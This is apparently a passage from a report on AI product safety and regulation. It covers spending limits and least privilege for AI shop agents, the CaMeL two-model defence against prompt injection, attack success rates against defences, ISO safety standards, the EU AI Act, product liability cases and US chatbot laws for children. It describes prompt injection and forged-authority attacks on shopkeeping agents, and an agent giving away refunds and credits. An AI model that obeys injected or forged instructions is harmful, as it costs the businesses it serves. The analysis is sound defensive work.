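Such rules have to cover every way of giving money away. A minimum price alone would not have stopped Cash's refunds and store credits. A better rule would limit the total value of discounts, refunds, credits and free goods in a week. The newsroom's $80 limit had a similar gap because it applied to each order separately. Twelve $80 orders would total $960, nearly the whole starting balance.

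Seymour Cash set a minimum profit margin of 50 per cent, which means charging at least twice the cost. The rule was only a sentence in a message, and Cash could make exceptions. If the rule had been enforced in code, nobody could have talked Cash into breaking it, but a manager also couldn't have sold sandwiches cheaply when they were about to expire. Owners need some way to make exceptions, and the person who approves them should not be the one who benefits.

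Human approval is a weaker guarantee than a fixed rule. Stern had to approve purchases during the first newsroom test, but the PlayStation still arrived. She was there to see what would happen, so a manager spending her own money might act differently. But a busy manager who has approved 50 orders of crisps may not look closely at the next order. It makes sense to let small, routine orders through and require approval only for unusual ones, with the item, price and total spending clearly shown.

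Least privilege, a principle from computer security, means giving each program only the powers its task requires. The agent that chats with customers could suggest a price, and a separate program that never reads the chat could set it. The joke cost the Chevrolet dealer so little mainly because its chatbot could not complete a sale. Least privilege does not limit what an agent says, however. Air Canada's chatbot could not issue a refund, but the airline still had to pay because of what the chatbot told a customer.

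### Checking who is speaking and what a page may do

An identity check can establish that a message came from a particular account, but the software also needs a list of what each account may do. If only two named people at Andon Labs could suspend Cash, Long's minutes would have had no effect, however convincing they looked. These controls protect against forged authority, but not against a stolen account, a manager who joins the deception, or customers who ask for a discount under their own names.

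Separating trusted from untrusted text is harder. It helps to mark where a web page begins and ends and tell the model not to follow instructions inside it, but the model may still follow them. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, enforces a stricter separation by using two models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted pages but cannot use any tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from.

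In a shop, the second model might read a supplier's website and return only a product name, a price and a delivery date. Instructions hidden on the page would then be unable to add a purchase to the plan. The supplier could still lie about the price or the date, so the shop would need to compare suppliers or pay on delivery. The design is less suited to dealing with customers, because a shopkeeper has to act on what they ask for and cannot treat all their messages as data.

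### Can training eliminate prompt injection?

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that models will resist wording that was not in their training. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully prevented. It compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely to ever be fully solved.

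Attack success rates vary widely with the attacker's effort. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser succeeded about 1 per cent of the time in its own test, which it said was still a meaningful risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A defence that stops existing attacks may therefore do little against someone who has studied it.

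Even a low success rate adds up when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. The EU AI Act's security duty for high-risk systems covers manipulation by outsiders, but no developer can yet promise that every attempt will fail. It is more realistic for a shop to assume that some will succeed and to limit in advance how much each can cost.

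Monitoring limits how long a successful attack lasts. Software could have detected immediately that every price in the newsroom had dropped to zero, stopped sales and alerted a person. Subtler losses, such as a small discount for every customer, take longer to appear in the accounts. Someone must also have the power to act on an alarm. When Claudius declared Mihir chief executive, Anthropic's staff could take back control, but a company with thousands of such agents would need automatic stops and enough people to review them.

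## What law and safety standards require makers to foresee

Makers could have predicted most of the failures described so far, at least in outline. Whether the law required them to depends on the product and the country. Standards for machines, medical devices and cars have long required makers to plan for misuse, and the EU has included the same idea in its AI law. In the United States, the duty has come mostly from lawsuits after someone was hurt, but since 2025 several states have also passed rules on children and chatbots.

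### Four engineering standards

ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives the committees that write safety standards a common vocabulary, so its definitions appear in many other standards. It ties foreseeable misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour", which, according to a note, includes that of children, older people and people with disabilities. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Under the guide, makers have to reduce risk to a level that society accepts for that kind of product, which is lower for a toy than for a chainsaw, but they do not have to remove every risk.

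ISO 12100 sets out how to find and reduce hazards in machines. The designer first describes who will use the machine, where and for how long, then looks for hazards in normal use and misuse. The standard lists behaviour to consider, including carelessness, reflexes when something goes wrong, taking the easiest way to do a job, and the behaviour of children. The designer then removes hazards, adds guards and warns users, in that order.

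ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, distinguishes the chance that a dangerous situation arises from the chance that it then injures someone. It also requires the maker to keep collecting reports after the device goes on sale and to revise its risk analysis. A maker that cannot reduce a risk any further may weigh it against the device's medical benefit. A toymaker could hardly justify the risks of a talking bear this way, because the bear has no medical purpose.

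A car can crash even when no part has failed, for example when a working camera mistakes a pale trailer for the sky. ISO 21448 covers such cases, along with foreseeable misuse such as a driver who stops watching the road. It requires the maker to reduce known dangerous situations and search for others, partly by testing on real roads. Of the four standards, this one fits chatbots best, because nothing in Kumma had broken when it told testers where to find knives. But the standard leaves out deliberate tampering, so it may not cover an owner who hangs a weight on the steering wheel.

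Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. A court may still treat them as evidence of what a careful maker does.

### A reading tutor, step by step

Suppose a company sells schools a tablet app that listens to children aged six to nine read aloud, corrects them, chooses the next story and chats about the plot. The company's first step is to list the users, who include the pupils, a four-year-old sister who picks up the tablet, an older brother, parents and teachers. Some pupils will have a stammer or an accent that the speech software handles badly.

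The company then lists what these people are likely to do with the app, what harm could follow, and which measures would reduce it.

| Likely misuse | Possible harm | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child asks how a character lit a fire | Burns | Editors write the discussion of each story in advance | Unusual questions get a dull reply |
| A child tells the tutor that someone hurts her | The abuse continues | A prepared reply leads her to an adult she trusts | The app misses indirect hints |
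| A teacher groups pupils by their scores alone | A pupil with a stammer lands in the wrong group | The teacher gets recordings with each score | A busy teacher may not listen to them |
| An older brother teaches the app rude words | His sister hears them later | The app forgets each conversation | Rude replies until the session ends |

Next it rates each risk. For the question about fire, suppose that 20,000 children use the app, one in 50 asks something like this in a year, the model gives usable instructions one time in 20, and one child in ten tries them:

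20,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 2 children a year.

That is too many for a reading app. If the editors' prepared replies cut usable instructions to one time in 1,000, the figure falls to 0.04 a year, or one child every 25 years. A warning on the start screen would barely change any of these numbers.

Last, the company has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It might accept one child harmed every 25 years, but that estimate rests on guesses. If ten times as many children ask about fire, it becomes one every two and a half years. The company therefore has to record what children ask after the launch and repeat the calculation. It also has to check whether a safety measure has created a new hazard. For example, prepared discussions make the fire question safer, but they would make the app worse for a child who is being hurt if it had no separate reply for her.

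### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns much of this procedure into law. *Article 3* of the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems goes beyond Guide 51 and suits AI agents that interact with one another. The company behind a system, which the Act calls the provider, sets the system's intended purpose partly through its advertising.

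The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must identify the risks of intended use, evaluate those of foreseeable misuse, account for what it learns after launch, and adopt measures to address the risks. It must favor safer design first, then controls, then providing information. It must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and any remaining risk must be "acceptable".

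Article 9 is loosely worded in places. The step on adopting measures refers only to the risks of intended use, which could suggest that providers must evaluate misuse but need not address it. The more sensible reading is that they must address both, because a later paragraph requires them to reduce all the risks they have evaluated, as far as technically feasible. Article 9 also tells providers to consider harm to people under 18, but only "in view of its intended purpose". A company that sells a product for adults could argue that it has little need to consider children, even if thousands use it.

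The EU AI Act doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for calibrating the Act's requirements. For most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, with no outside auditor.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to enable the human overseer to understand the system's limits and to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much (wording as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Awareness is a weak remedy, since Tesla's drivers trusted their cars too much despite having read many reminders. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, argues that the Act does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce.

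Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* sets out providers' duty to maintain accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a system's outputs can go wrong through hostile or innocent causes, either of which can affect the model, its input or its training data. For the reading tutor, innocent causes would include a reader's stammer, and hostile causes would include someone deliberately corrupting the stories used to train it.

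These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The reading tutor would probably count, because the Act's list includes systems that schools use to evaluate learning. A general chatbot or companion app usually would not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that AI agents do not necessarily count either, and that relatively little of the Act deals with malicious misuse. The AI shopkeeper in the paper's opening example, Anthropic's vending machine, would probably not have been subject to these duties. Other parts of the Act, including a ban on exploiting age-related vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, do apply to ordinary chatbots.

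The high-risk duties have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the list of sensitive uses and a year later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which covers the app that pupils in Almendralejo used on their classmates.

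One argument for the delay is that companies still lack detailed standards to follow. For instance, the European standard on cybersecurity for AI was only a draft in May 2026 (Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

Regulators enforce the AI Act, so an injured person needs another route to compensation, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online, but exempts free open-source software developed outside a business. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

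A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The harm can include medically recognised psychological damage, which matters for companion chatbots. Purely financial loss does not count, so a passenger misled about a fare by a chatbot, as Moffatt was by Air Canada's, would have to sue on other grounds. If a company refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

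EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older rules for a while, because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

### Defects and warnings in American courts

American product liability is mostly state law. In a design-defect claim, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, while courts in others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that better instructions or warnings would have prevented the harm. Courts that follow the Restatement, the leading legal guide, do not let a company rely on a warning if the company could reasonably have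 made the design safer.

Product liability law applies to an app only if the app counts as a product. In May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies, the case over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of a proper age check, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

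Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed the mother's allegations were true and left the speech question open. A commentary on Mondaq overstates her decision by describing it as a ruling that AI-generated language has no First Amendment protection. The settlement in January 2026 ended the case before a higher court could consider either point. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to.

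It is also hard to separate the app from its ideas. An age check is clearly part of the app. A chatbot's tendency to declare love results from design choices in its training and instructions, but it reaches the user as words. If courts treat every such tendency as expression, companies will escape liability for much of what makes a companion chatbot risky.

American internet companies also often rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects them from liability as publishers of what other people post. This defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected it for chatbots. Claims about design have also succeeded against social media companies. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that addictive features of YouTube and Instagram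 had harmed her mental health. That verdict concerned feeds, not chatbots, and OpenAI is still arguing in San Francisco that ChatGPT is not a product.

In such a trial, the jury probably could not treat Character.AI's later decision to close open-ended chat to minors as proof of a defect. American courts generally bar that use of a later repair, since allowing it would discourage companies from making repairs. A plaintiff could still use the decision to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denied it.

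### State and federal rules for children

Legislators have started to write down what a chatbot maker must foresee about children. The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human; respond to signs of self-harm | In force since November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is not human; refer users in crisis; filter explicit content for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
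| California, SB 1119 | Annual risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and crisis protocols | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| New York, Article 48 | No "unsafe" companion features for minors | Signed 28 October 2026; starts 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 867 | Four-year ban on chatbot toys | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| New York toy law | Five-year ban on toys with AI companions | Signed 24 November 2026; starts 22 February 2027 |
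| Federal GUARD Act | Verify ages; bar minors from AI companions | Senate committee approved it in April 2026; awaits a full Senate vote |
| Federal CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and controls | Introduced in April 2026; not passed |

The first two laws rely mainly on disclosure and crisis referrals, which are close to warnings. Common Sense Media withdrew its support for California's SB 243 over what critics called "industry-friendly exemptions", according to ArcaMax, before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in 2025. Hours later he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors if they were "foreseeably capable" of harm such as encouraging self-harm. No maker of a language model could meet that test if it were read literally, because almost any harmful reply is foreseeable at some low rate. The safety standards avoid this problem by taking into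 account how likely and how severe the harm is.

SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, comes closer to those standards. Companies must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that companies must notify parents when a child disables safety settings. The independent audit is stricter than the EU's approach, under which the reading-tutor company would mostly assess itself. But an audit that relies on benchmarks would have the same gaps as the benchmarks.

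New York's proposed law instead lists the features that lawmakers consider dangerous. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* describes 12 categories of these features. A chatbot could not tell a minor that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship, flatter, encourage secrecy, or ask unprompted emotional questions. It also could not use information about the child's health or well-being from an earlier session. The proposal's definition covers nearly any program that holds a continuing conversation, so it would probably include the reading tutor.

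A list of banned behaviours is easier to enforce than a general duty to foresee harm, but it can also block useful behaviour. The ban on using earlier information about well-being could prevent OpenAI's safety summaries from helping a New York teenager who hinted at suicide the day before. The ban on unprompted emotional questions might discourage a chatbot from asking a child how she hurt her arm. The law also doesn't define "flattery", though the reading tutor has to praise a child who reads well. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press (republished by Boston 25 News) that such terms raise questions about where ordinary responsiveness ends. Business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague (Atkins, 2026, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*). State rules that define the terms and allow for crisis responses would remove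 much of this problem.

The two toy bans differ in scope. Mondaq says California's covers toys for children under 16. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*, New York's covers toys for children 12 and under, and defines an AI companion as software that imitates a continuing relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations. A robot that doesn't remember them, like Miko 3, might therefore fall outside the New York ban, even though it gave a dangerous answer about jumping. Fines can reach $15,000 a day for each violation. Shops can still sell these toys for Christmas 2026.

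The two main Senate bills differ on age checks. The GUARD Act would require them, and would make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conversation or solicit self-harm. The CHATBOT Act would not require age checks, so it would largely fail to protect a child who gives a false age. Unlike the GUARD Act, it would let parents sue. Nhando points out that neither bill would make a company act when a child is in crisis, even after 377 flagged messages. The House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, in June 2026, but CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* notes that Congress has yet to pass a chatbot law.

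### Privacy and adults' access

A company has to check every user's age to identify the children. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification has proved ineffective on social media. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Adults also lose some privacy to age checks, for example when they send a selfie to appeal ChatGPT's estimate of their age.

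New York's law requires companies to offer at least one age check that needs no government ID and keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the age data after use. An adult who declines every check gets the version for minors, which is a fairly small loss if the main difference is less flattery. Under the GUARD Act, the same adult would apparently lose access. The less intrusive methods mostly estimate age and make mistakes, so a law that accepts them should also require companies to publish their error rates for adults and for children.

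### Bans that take away help

Tech:NYC, an industry group, says that protecting children "should not mean cutting them off from tools that help them learn" (Khaleej Times, *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots*, 2026). The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, told Congress that the GUARD Act's definition of a chatbot could keep young people from AI tutors and language-learning programs (Tulfo and Liu, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*, 2026).

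The objection is stronger against a ban on access than against a ban on features. New York pupils can still get help with fractions from a chatbot, provided it does not claim to miss them. The Toy Association prefers studying the safety of AI toys to a moratorium, but New York's ban is temporary, and the bill that lawmakers passed set up a task force to study how such toys affect development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. So far, there is little evidence that young children lose much without these toys. Lonely teenagers are a harder case, because the studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness did not include minors, and nobody knows what lonely teenagers would do instead of using chatbots.

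### Costs for small companies

An audit costs a small company far more per user than a large one. If it costs $100,000, a tutoring start-up with 10,000 users pays $10 for each, while a company with 100 million users pays a tenth of a cent. Different rules in each state add to the cost. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. Large companies can also influence the rules. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to word state laws to exempt some of their key products, and OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119.

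Legislators could vary the duty with the risk, which would be better than exempting small companies, since a small company made Kumma. The maker of a spelling app that cannot hold a conversation could file a short assessment, while the maker of any product that talks freely with six-year-olds would need the full audit. A public set of test conversations would also save each start-up from writing its own, but auditors would need to keep some conversations secret so that companies could not train their products to pass.

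### What users and parents owe

A user's fault does not show that the maker did enough, because the standards treat predictable carelessness as something to design for. OpenAI blamed Raine's death partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, and Tesla blames the driver who dropped his phone. Users do have duties, and the law already divides responsibility. The Benavides jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, and the EU's directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly to blame.

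How much care a user owes also depends on what he can know and do. A lawyer can look up a case, so he deserves most of the blame for citing one that doesn't exist. A driver can watch the road, though the product's design may make that harder. A six-year-old cannot assess the language model in a toy at all. Her parents can supervise her, but only if they know what the toy might say, and the maker has most of that information.
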